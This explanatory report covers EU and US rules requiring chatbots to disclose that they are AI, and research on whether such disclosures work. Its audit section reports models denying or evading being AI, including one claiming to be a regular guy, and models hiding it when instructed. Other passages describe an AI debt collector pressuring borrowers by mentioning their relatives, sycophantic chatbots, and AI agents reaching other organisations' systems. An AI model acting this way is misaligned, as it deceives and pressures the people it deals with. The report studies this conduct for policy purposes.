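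If a newspaper uses AI to summarise an article about a town council's decision, the summary needs a label unless an editor has reviewed it. A website can't avoid labelling by having a second AI system edit the text and a person tidy the grammar. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find the name or function of whoever is responsible, along with contact details.

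This standard is demanding and, like meaningful human involvement in decisions, depends on competence and authority. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and readers can't check whether one took place. An unlabeled article might come from a journalist, from an AI system and a careful editor, or from an AI system and a publisher breaking the law. Only the publisher's records could show which. The exemption rewards real review, but it gives publishers an equal incentive to exaggerate a superficial one.

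It is also harder to defend if the aim is honesty as well as accuracy, because a reader who cares whether a human wrote an opinion piece can't find that out from a fact-checker's approval.

### A helpdesk that mixes AI and human replies

Suppose Ellie now drafts all 1,000 replies that the clothes shop's helpdesk sends each day. Of these, 600 go straight to customers. Staff approve another 300 with a click, at a rate of 120 an hour. For the remaining 100, an employee named Priya checks the draft against the customer's order, corrects it if necessary and sends it under her own name.

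The 600 untouched replies need disclosure, even if a supervisor watches the queue and could stop any of them. Priya's 100 replies do not, at least in conversations she mainly handles. If she fixes one message in a chat that Ellie otherwise runs, it is hard to call her the customer's main contact, so the exemption may not apply.

The 300 quick approvals are the difficult cases. At 120 an hour, staff have 30 seconds for each reply. That may be enough to confirm a delivery date but probably not to decide whether someone is entitled to a refund. The Commission doesn't define "properly reviewed" for customer service. Its detailed standard for human review applies to published text, not private replies to customers. A regulator might still apply that standard, and would then probably reject approvals by people who hadn't examined the substance of the reply.

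A line at the top of the chat saying that "AI helps with some of our replies" is unlikely to solve the problem, because customers couldn't tell which replies it meant. A safer design would label each AI reply that nobody had properly reviewed and show Priya's name on the replies she sends. The helpdesk software's provider has to make that possible, so the software must record what staff did with each draft. A click on "approve" is easy to record, but it doesn't prove that anyone read the message.

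### The dates and the code of practice

Chatbots have had to comply with Article 50(1) since 2 August 2026, even if they were already in use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act a few weeks before the duties began, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output under Article 50(2). A system that both chats and generates images got the extra four months only for the marking.

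Deepfakes made before August don't need to be labelled retroactively. AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a label if it was generated before August but published afterwards, unless the human-review exemption applies.

The guidelines were late, but companies had to comply from 2 August whether or not the guidelines were in force. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explained that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted and offers translations.

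In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for AI-generated content, which companies can sign. Under the code, providers should use several layers of machine-readable marking and deployers should label deepfakes and certain texts, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The firm also reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, have judged the code adequate.

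Signing the code makes it easier for a company to demonstrate compliance, and regulators may take signing into account when they set a fine, but it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code, and warns that these companies may receive more requests for information.

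The code covers only Articles 50(2) and 50(4). Chatbot providers have no equivalent code for telling people they are talking to an AI, so Ellie's maker has to rely on the guidelines.

### Enforcement so far

A breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a vendor with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. The 2026 amendments extended this lower cap to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms.

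National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It also has exclusive responsibility for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore deal with OpenAI over ChatGPT, while a national authority would deal with a small company that built Ellie on someone else's model.

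This division could matter in practice. In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the European Union gave member states' delay in setting up their authorities as one reason for postponing the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone identity disclosure.

The AI Office has started work, though apparently not on chatbot notices. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on Euronews reporting, describes requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, sent after AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems.

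*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the AI Office's detailed procedures for fines were still in draft in October. Under that draft, certain investigative steps would each restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, with a maximum of ten years.

No public case under Article 50 seems to exist yet. After only four months, that is weak evidence of whether companies comply, and a national authority could be making inquiries without announcing them.

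### No right to a human

*EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes Article 50 as requiring transparency about AI without restricting it. Article 50 gives people no right to reach a human or to contest what the AI has told them. Ellie could say she is an AI, refuse a valid refund request and offer no way to reach a human, and her provider would still comply with Article 50(1).

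Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. If Ellie's notice was missing, the authority could order the provider to add one or impose a fine. Neither step would get the customer a refund or require anyone at the shop to look at the claim again. Article 14 covers human oversight and Article 86 covers explanations of individual decisions, but both concern high-risk systems, and a clothes shop's refund bot would not ordinarily be one.

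## Whether the notice is given, noticed and worth repeating

A disclosure law can work only if companies give the notice and people take it in. Even then, the notice's effect depends on what people already knew. Some don't know they are talking to an AI and can learn it from the notice. Others know but still thank the chatbot, confide in it or grow attached to it. The notice can affect them only by reminding them of what they already know.

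### What chatbots answer when people ask

Most published audits test whether an AI model says it is an AI when a user asks. Their results matter most under Utah's general rule, which requires disclosure when a user clearly asks, but the European Commission also expects systems to identify themselves as AI on request.

The largest of these audits is *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers gave 17 text models and 6 speech models ordinary roles, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosing that they were AI. They asked the models direct questions that real people had written or spoken, such as "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" The text models identified themselves as AI in 8% to 92% of answers, depending on the model, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1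 86%, so these figures can quickly become outdated.

Two smaller audits used different questions. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked six text models directly whether they were human or AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) asked 16 models how they had acquired their expertise, a question that let them mention being AI but did not require it. In all three audits, models disclosed less often when they were given a role to play.

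| Audit | No role | With a role | Told to hide that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues, direct questions | Almost 100% for most models | Under 50% for most models | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, direct questions to the six best performers | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |
| Diep, questions about expertise | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | Not tested |

Evasive answers also count as failures, so a low figure doesn't mean that every failed answer was a lie. In the tests by Gausen and colleagues, one model claimed to be "Marcus—just a regular guy", while another evaded the question by calling it "kinda deep".

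Whoever writes a bot's instructions can change these figures with one sentence. When Diep told models playing a neurosurgeon to answer honestly if asked about their true nature, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Lowering the rate is even easier. In *RealityTest*, disclosure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from close to 90% with no role to below 5% when it was given a role and told never to say it was an AI.

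Many people also don't ask in a way that would trigger a duty like Utah's. *RealityTest* showed 784 people from 49 countries a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about this. Some people probed indirectly, for example by asking "Are you married?" or proposing a video call. Another 37% did not probe at all, though some of them had misunderstood the task. If 31% of customers asked directly and the bot answered 86% of them honestly, only about 27% would learn the truth this way.

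These audits tested models, not the products companies build with them. A shop can put a notice above the chat regardless of the model's answers. The results therefore show that asking a chatbot is an unreliable way to find out whether it is an AI, but they don't show how many companies are breaking the law.

### Notices in live products and newspapers

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many customer service bots identify themselves. The nearest evidence is a survey of 503 UK adults, also part of *RealityTest*, in which 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 90% of the experiences they described involved customer service. This suggests that many people received no notice or missed it, but some may have been talking to a human who sounded like a machine.

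Audits of companion apps have looked more at design than at compliance. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps in late 2025 and recorded features that might manipulate users or make the characters seem human. On one of them, Linky, both AI characters and real people can message the user, and the researchers could not always tell which was which. A general notice that the app contains AI characters would not solve this, because users need to know whether each message came from an AI or a person.

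A notice can also be present but easy to miss. Gausen and colleagues reproduce January 2026 screenshots of the notices on Claude and Character.AI, which are both in small type. They suggest that the companies may have made the notices unobtrusive on purpose, to satisfy the rules without spoiling the experience for users.

The figure for newspapers is firmer, although it concerns content labels, not identity disclosure. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 had one that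 allowed AI, and 2 had one that banned it.

That result depends on the detector, Pangram, and two of the study's co-authors also wrote Pangram's technical report. But an outside test found that Pangram wrongly flags only 0.08% of human writing. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes. How the journalists used AI is less certain. Pangram classed 43% of the flagged articles as a mixture of human and AI writing, and some of the journalists who wrote them may have used AI only to polish their prose.

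American newspapers generally had no legal duty to label these articles, so the audit measures what publishers do voluntarily. Even the EU rules would exempt many of the articles if an editor had properly reviewed them. Editors probably had not always done so. Russell and colleagues found at least one made-up or incorrect claim in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, compared with 5 of 100 that it had classed as human-written.

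### How many people notice

*Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024) reports an experiment on whether customers notice a disclosure. In it, 194 online participants complained to a bot named Sara about an imaginary pizza that had arrived late, cold and with the wrong toppings. Sara offered everyone a full refund. About half the participants saw the greeting "My name is Sara, a chatbot from Yummy to Eat". The others saw the same greeting without the words "a chatbot".

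Only 24% of those who received the disclosure later picked out the greeting that contained it, while 55% chose the version without it. The 24% figure may understate how many people noticed the disclosure, because they had to choose between two nearly identical sentences after the chat. Someone could have noticed the word "chatbot" and then forgotten where they had read it.

Far more people remembered a larger notice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of them remembered the label. But memory is unreliable here too, since 29.5% of the group that saw no label said they had seen one.

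The two results suggest that the form of a notice matters a great deal, though the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and recall questions. This should concern European regulators, because the Commission lets providers disclose in a chatbot's first message. "Hi, I'm Ellie, an AI system" is close to the greeting that three quarters of Sara's customers failed to pick out. A company could comply with Article 50 by using this greeting and still leave many customers unaware that they had received a notice.

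### Why Sara's notice seemed to have no effect

In the pizza experiment, disclosure had no significant effect on whether people thought Sara was human, how human they found her, or how strongly they felt they were with someone. Later experiments help distinguish between several possible reasons for this.

The first result is unclear. Without the notice, 26.6% of participants thought Sara was human, compared with 14% of those who received it. Van der Goot and colleagues reported a p-value of .072, above the usual cutoff of .05. This means that if the notice had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Their test treated "I do not know" as a separate answer. Comparing everyone who answered "human" with everyone else (25 of 94 people against 14 of 100) gives a p-value of about .03, but this is only weak evidence because choosing a test after seeing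 the data makes a positive result less trustworthy. Still, the notice may have corrected nearly half of the people who would otherwise have thought Sara was human.

There is no such hint for the social measures. On a seven-point scale, people who received the notice rated their sense of Sara's presence at 5.83, and the others at 5.79. A sample of 194 could easily miss a small effect, but much larger experiments have found the same thing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out an effect of more than about 5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 2,610 people and found that a constant banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any of their measures.

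Inattention can't explain all of these results either, since almost everyone in the policy experiment remembered the label. A better explanation is that the label told them nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. People did react when the card carrying the label told them something they didn't know. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr added the chatbot's persuasive instructions to it, participants rated the chatbot about 5 points colder and the conversation as more manipulative.

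Even without the notice, 67% of Sara's customers identified her as non-human. In interviews before the experiment, seven of the eight people who had tried both versions of the bot had recognised the version without the notice as a machine. They mentioned that it replied too fast, asked for the same information twice and made no typing errors. For people who noticed the notice, it mainly confirmed what they suspected.

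The notice was still useful to some interviewees. One said that knowing she was talking to a chatbot meant there was "no need to be polite", which saved her time and energy. Marchegiani's customer Smith did not have this information. But most interviewees continued to describe the chatbot, Sara, as friendly and helpful. One said, "She still helped me, even though it's a machine."

The refund, which the interviewees kept mentioning, probably explains part of that generosity. The experiment can't show how people would react to a disclosed bot that refused them a refund. It also took place in June 2021 with a scripted bot, and today's chatbots are less likely to ask for the same order time twice. As those clues disappear, more people may need the notice to know they are talking to a bot.

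### What happens when people see the notice every day

Banner blindness comes from habituation, in which people pay less attention to something they see repeatedly if nothing follows from it. A customer may read the strip at the top of a chat window on their first visit, but by the fiftieth they have learned that it never contains anything they need, and they look straight at the conversation. Gausen and colleagues warn that habituation can weaken notices in this way.

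There is little direct evidence of how fast this happens to AI notices. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports signs of banner blindness to warnings about AI-generated information. Participants who saw a warning at the top of the page rated its influence at 3.11, and those who saw no warning gave almost the same rating (3.12). This is consistent with people ignoring the banner, but the measure is not very sensitive if people give that rating to a warning they never saw. The warnings were also about accuracy, rather than notices identifying an AI.

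The other experiments measured a single conversation. The 97.8% recall rate is for a prominent label that people saw for the first time in a study, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effects of disclosure may weaken as people get used to it.

Habituation matters little when the notice never changes and the user already knows its content, but it matters more when the notice contains new information. For example, a customer of the clothes shop who has stopped reading labels would miss the change from Ellie's unreviewed replies to ones Priya has checked.

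### The case for reminders

Several state laws require companion apps to repeat the notice every few hours. The simplest reason is that awareness might fade during a long and absorbing relationship. *RealityTest* treats companion and role-play apps as cases where users start out knowing that they are talking to an AI but may become less sure of this over time. There is little evidence for this, however. Only 7 of the 356 reports of uncertainty that the researchers collected from their survey and Reddit involved companion or therapy bots.

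A stronger reason to repeat the notice is that the apps constantly suggest that their characters are like people, and one notice at the start does little to counter months of such messages. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of human-like design in the five apps. The most common kind, with 61 instances, implied that the character had feelings, desires or other inner states. Replika, for example, keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. When the researchers told Nomi's character that they were leaving, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

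New York's reminder must say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" as well as that it is not human, according to Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, an interview published by Michigan State University. A user can know that a character is software and still believe that it misses them. That user could learn something from the statement about emotion, even though they already know the companion is not human. The experiments on Sara, the policy chatbot and the constant banner did not test the statement about emotion.

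The case for reminders is therefore mostly inferred from what the apps do and from a plausible idea about attention. It lacks a trial showing that companion users who get reminders become less attached.

### The case against them

The main critics are Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper they published in February 2026. They make three claims, some better supported than others.

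They argue, first, that reminders may do nothing for people who already know they are talking to an AI. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become attached to them despite knowing they are AI. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise reports that users found emotional significance in conversations they knew were artificial. This is good evidence that knowledge doesn't prevent attachment, but weaker evidence about reminders, because knowing something in the background is different from having a message interrupt a conversation.

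The critics also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone tends to create closeness. Each step has some support, but the critics are inferring that a reminder would set off the whole sequence.

One small experiment casts doubt on the first step. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes how Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. Participants wrote more to Sam and found him more comforting, even though most suspected that both were chatbots. This is a clear example of people responding socially to what they knew, or at least suspected, was a chatbot. But with so few people and short conversations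 on fairly neutral topics, the experiment can't show how lonely people behave with a companion they have known for months.

The most serious claim is that reminders could cause distress. Campos-Castillo told Higley about a "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who had no one else to talk to: "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". Such accounts show that people can feel this sadness, but not how often a reminder would cause it or how long it would last. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They infer this from individual cases, and no experiment has tested it.

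The first and last of these claims are hard to reconcile. A reminder can only hurt someone who notices it, and noticing it might also loosen an unhealthy attachment. Both claims could still be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. The critics accept that reminders may help in some contexts, and they want research into when to send them. New York's fixed interval doesn't account for context, so the reminder at the third hour may reach one user who is playing a word game and another who is describing a bereavement.

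For immersive uses such as role-play, Gausen and colleagues instead prefer that the AI stay in character but always identify itself when asked. This avoids unwelcome interruptions and leaves the choice to the user. But it doesn't help people who never think to ask, and the audits show that current models don't answer reliably enough for users to depend on this approach.

### Labels and feeling heard

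Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether labels make people feel less emotionally supported. The test was part of their research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side, then rated how much it had made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

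The plain AI banner made no detectable difference to these ratings. Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, also made no detectable difference to the ratings, but they slightly reduced trust. So the banners did not take away the comfort, which critics of reminders fear would happen, or weaken the emotional pull, which lawmakers hope for. This is the best experimental evidence on the question, but the participants were meeting the chatbot for the first time and exchanged only eight messages with it. The main measures did not include distress, and a banner that stays in place is less intrusive than a message that appears in the middle of a conversation.

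An earlier paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), which Ibrahim and colleagues cite for their measure of feeling understood, found instead that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label reduces this effect. Both findings can be right. A label may make words less comforting if the reader might otherwise have believed a person wrote them. Someone who opens a chatbot to talk about a quarrel already knows the replies come from AI, so a label doesn't change what they believe.

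A direct test would randomly assign companion users to receive no reminders, a reminder every three hours, or an honest answer on request, and would track their attachment and distress for several months. Researchers could also make a rougher comparison between adult users in New York, where the law requires reminders every three hours, and those in California, where it does not. This comparison would not work if the apps send the same notice to users in both states.

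## How customers behave when a bot says what it is

The experiments on Sara and on companion labels measured what people noticed and felt. Field experiments measure what real customers do, such as whether they stay on the line, buy, pay or pledge. In one, a company lost most of its sales when its bot identified itself at the start of the call. In another, the company lost some conversations but had no detectable loss of business.

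### A loan offer by phone

In the best-known experiment, published in *Frontiers*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a tightly scripted sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, the bot told some customers at the start that it was a bot, told others later, and never told the rest.

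The undisclosed bot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself as a bot before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by 79.7%, to roughly that of inexperienced workers.

The abstract gives this fall only in relative terms, and the absolute loss depends on how many customers would have bought without the disclosure. If 20% would have bought, disclosure would reduce that to about 4%, a loss of 16 percentage points. If only 5% would have bought, it would reduce that to about 1%, a loss of 4 points.

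Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it, bought less and had much shorter calls. They also thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic. The result held up when the researchers checked for hang-ups, so hang-ups don't explain all of it. Luo and colleagues conclude that customers were reacting to a subjective perception of machines, since the bot was objectively competent. But it was competent at selling loans, and a customer may reasonably want more than that from a loan adviser.

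The loss was smaller when the bot disclosed late and when customers had previous experience with AI. The effect of experience is a good reason to treat 79.7% as a historical figure, because far more people have now talked to a capable AI system than had in 2019. The same notice might put off fewer customers today, but measuring the difference would take a new experiment.

Many of the newer experiments with generative AI don't test disclosure. For example, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers a pre-sale service chatbot that an online retailer tested on 44,000 consumers in late 2023. The aim was to measure how adding AI to a company's existing workflow affects sales, so the results don't show what happens when the company tells customers about the AI.

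### A load for a truck driver

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) describes an experiment with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with goods to carry. The experiment randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to receive calls from one of six versions of a voice bot. The bot asked whether the driver still ran a certain route, described a load and asked if the driver could take it.

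One version added to the greeting a disclosure that the researchers translate as "I am an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics". Others made the bot sound more human by adding interjections such as "well" and "gosh", filler words such as "so, um", or both. The last version combined the disclosure with both interjections and filler words.

Xu and colleagues' online appendix contains the estimates behind these approximate rates:

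| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | 35% |
| Plain, with disclosure | 74% | 36% |
| Interjections | 91% | 46% |
| Filler words | 92% | 55% |
| Interjections and filler words | 92% | 49% |
| Interjections and filler words, with disclosure | 87% | 50% |

The paper's abstract reports that disclosure reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. That means 11 percentage points, from 85% to 74%, which is a relative fall of 13%.

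Disclosure did not detectably change the share of all drivers who showed interest in the load. The margin of error allows for a loss of about 2.4 points, far smaller than the drop in loan sales. Among the drivers who responded, interest was about 7.5 points higher with disclosure. The most likely reason is that most of the drivers who dropped out weren't going to take the load anyway. But the experiment can't rule out that disclosure put off some interested drivers and won over others.

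Disclosure lowered the response rate by 5.5 points even when the bot used human-like speech such as "um". *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, nevertheless presents this as a way for companies to be honest without losing performance. It says that the improvement from human-like speech was similar with or without disclosure, which is true of interest in the load but not of responses.

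Xu and colleagues suggest that human-like speech works by increasing trust. They found that drivers told the human-sounding bots more about themselves, such as where their trucks were. Adding filler words alone raised the share of drivers who gave such information by about 11 percentage points. This is indirect evidence of trust, since people may also say more when a conversation flows better.

The remedy is also awkward because a machine doesn't need to hesitate, so its "um" falsely suggests a human speaker. Drivers who hear and remember the disclosure aren't deceived, but those who miss it are even less likely to realize they're talking to a machine. The platform has adopted the human-like speech. Xu and colleagues compared 572 drivers' calls before and after the change and found that responses rose by about 7 points and interest by about 12, though there was no control group.

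### Why the losses differ so much

The 79.7% figure is a fall in purchases, while the 11% figure from the trucking experiment is a fall in responses. The closest measure to a purchase in that experiment is interest in the load, which didn't fall detectably, so the gap between the two experiments is even wider than the gap between 79.7% and 11%.

What each bot was offering may partly explain the difference. The financial company's bot was selling a loan, while the freight bot was offering paid work to drivers who make their living from it and may lose a job if they hang up.

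The two bots also asked for different levels of commitment. Drivers who said yes had only agreed to hear more, because the bot told them that someone would discuss the price later. The loan customers had to decide on the offer within about a minute, according to *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Customers have reason to be more careful about a bot when no human will check the deal.

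The freight bot's disclosure may also have been less clear. Just after calling itself "an AI customer service", it said "I am the dispatcher". Dispatchers are normally people, so some drivers may have been unsure whether they were talking to a bot or a person.

Familiarity with the company probably explains less. The drivers were already registered with the platform, and the loan customers also knew their lender, since Choi and colleagues describe the offer as a renewal. Because the two experiments differ in all these respects, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

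### Asking borrowers to pay

Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both humans and AI to phone people who had missed a loan payment. The experiment did not test a disclosure, but the AI had a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise as non-human. The results therefore show how people treat a caller they can probably tell is a machine.

The lender randomly assigned some overdue debts to AI callers through the fifth day after the missed payment, and then to human callers. Human callers handled a comparison group throughout. By day five, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance than the human callers. Most of that gap closed once humans took over, but 0.8 points remained on day 30 and barely shrank over the next 11 months.

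To find out why, the researchers looked at the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds than on a human caller, but their conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average. The share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise they made to the AI.

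Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel no moral duty to a machine and may find it less unpleasant to break a promise to one. That would fit the finding that borrowers listened to the AI but didn't feel bound by what they told it. But the AI was also a limited negotiator that sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and moved to end the call when a reply fitted none of them. A human with the same script might have done badly too, so the experiment can't show how much of the AI's poor performance came from being a machine and how much from its limited negotiating.

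### Telling customers about the humans

Many customer service bots are backed by staff who step in when the software can't answer. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, tested what happens when a company tells customers about these staff. Over two weeks in February 2019, they randomly assigned 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company to one of four versions of a chat. Every version began with identity disclosure, with the bot introducing itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot".

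Some customers also read at the start that a human colleague would answer if Lisa could not. Others read a similar message only when an employee stepped in. A third group received both messages, and the rest received neither. Customers who were not told when an employee stepped in instead read that Lisa was looking for an answer.

| What customers were told about staff | Average words per customer message | Average employee messages per chat | Average employee response time per chat |
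|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 minutes |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 0.88 minutes |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 minutes |
| Both times | 8.9 | 1.26 | 1.05 minutes |

Customers who knew that staff were involved wrote in a more human way, using longer and more complete sentences. In a follow-up online experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues found that people did this to make a good impression on the unseen employee. Unlike Marchegiani's customer Smith, they were right to think a person might be reading.

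Their politeness created more work for employees. Lisa answered automatically only when the software was more than 95% confident about what the customer wanted, and long, natural sentences were harder to classify than short phrases like "wrong bill". Customers who received both messages got about 70% more messages from employees than customers who received neither. Current language models handle full sentences much better, so politeness probably creates less extra work now.

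Customers were also more likely to ask for an employee if they had read at the start that staff were available, but only 3.3% of all chats included such a request. The disclosure took up extra staff time without significantly changing how often chats solved the customer's problem.

### Labels on projects and advertisements

Two other lines of research study content labels or similar notices that tell people AI helped make something. They show how disclosure affects spending and attention when there is no conversation with a bot to abandon.

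In August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to state whether and how they used AI in their projects. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) used this rule as a natural experiment. Using 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after the rule, it compared how funding changed for AI-related projects with how it changed for all the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. They had followed the same trend before it.

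After the change, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers, relative to other projects. For a project with typical funding (the sample's geometric mean), that would mean raising about $1,000 instead of $1,700, from 27 backers instead of 36.

However, the estimate may include more than the effect of disclosure because Kickstarter did not assign the rule at random. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by searching for about 130 keywords, such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". They found roughly 5,300 projects over the two years, but only 1,220 projects explicitly disclosed using AI, so many of the projects they counted as affected probably carried no disclosure. A wave of poor AI projects or growing public dislike of AI could also have lowered funding in the same months.

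Wang and Liang also ran four randomised online experiments, but these compared differently worded disclosures with each other, not with no disclosure. People were more willing to pledge when the statement was specific and sounded authentic. They were less willing when AI had done more of the work or when the tone was too enthusiastic, which made them suspect "AI washing", or deceptive claims about AI. So people do respond to the content of a disclosure, but a bare "this is AI" gives them much less information.

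The strongest result in advertising comes from researchers at New York University and Emory University. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that ads made entirely by AI attracted up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but that telling consumers about the AI cut the click-through rate by 31.5%. According to The Decoder, the 31.5% drop comes from the study's field test.

The absolute difference is small for any one viewer. On the ad platform studied in *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026), about 7 in every 1,000 ad views led to a click, so a fall of 31.5% would leave about 5. Netzer also found that AI-generated images did better than human-made ones only if they did not look AI-generated. People can apparently react to signs of AI much as they do to a label.

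MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes a separate set of eight studies, in which disclosure lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. People took the label as a sign that the company had made little effort, and assumed its product was poor as well. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker for brands that advertised their machine-driven efficiency.

Disclosure doesn't always reduce engagement. Wang and Liang cite research on short videos in which disclosure made people more willing to engage, particularly if they thought the AI was capable. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an online experiment by Mozafari and colleagues (2022) in which disclosing a chatbot made customers less likely to stay with a company when the service was critical, but more likely to stay when the service failed. Customers may stay after a failure because they forgive a bot for mistakes they would hold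 against an employee.

### Avoidance is not better judgement

These experiments show that disclosure can change behaviour, at least in some settings, but not that it helps people use AI better, which is the European Commission's aim.

A customer who hangs up before hearing the offer hasn't judged it. If the loan was a good one, they have lost money. Choi and colleagues call it attractive, which suggests that the notice may have led some customers to miss a worthwhile deal. But customers were better off hanging up if the loan was expensive or they already had too much debt.

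We can't tell from any of the experiments which happened more often, because they measured purchases, responses and clicks from the company's side. A better test would randomly vary both the disclosure and the quality of the offer. Suppose 20 in every 100 customers accept an offer from an undisclosed bot, whether the offer is good or bad. If disclosure reduces acceptance to 4 in both cases, it prevents 16 bad decisions and 16 good ones. If acceptance falls to 4 for bad offers but only to 18 for good ones, customers are judging the offers better.

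The trucking experiment is the most encouraging hint of this kind of sorting, since disclosure reduced the number of conversations but not the number of interested drivers. However, drivers who leave because they don't want the work save time without having spotted a bad offer. A driver's interest during the call also doesn't show whether they later carried the load or were happy with the price.

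If borrowers ignored the AI and didn't pay, the lender charged late fees of 0.1% of the overdue amount a day and reported them to credit agencies after 90 days. The AI also sometimes pressured borrowers by mentioning that the company might contact their parents or colleagues. Someone who felt less shame in front of a machine may have found it easier to resist that pressure, but may also have been more likely to fall behind on a debt they could have paid.

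People who stay in the conversation may be no better protected. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers were warned that the chatbot would promote certain products, but the warning didn't make its steering clear to them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labelled messages were about as persuasive as unlabelled ones.

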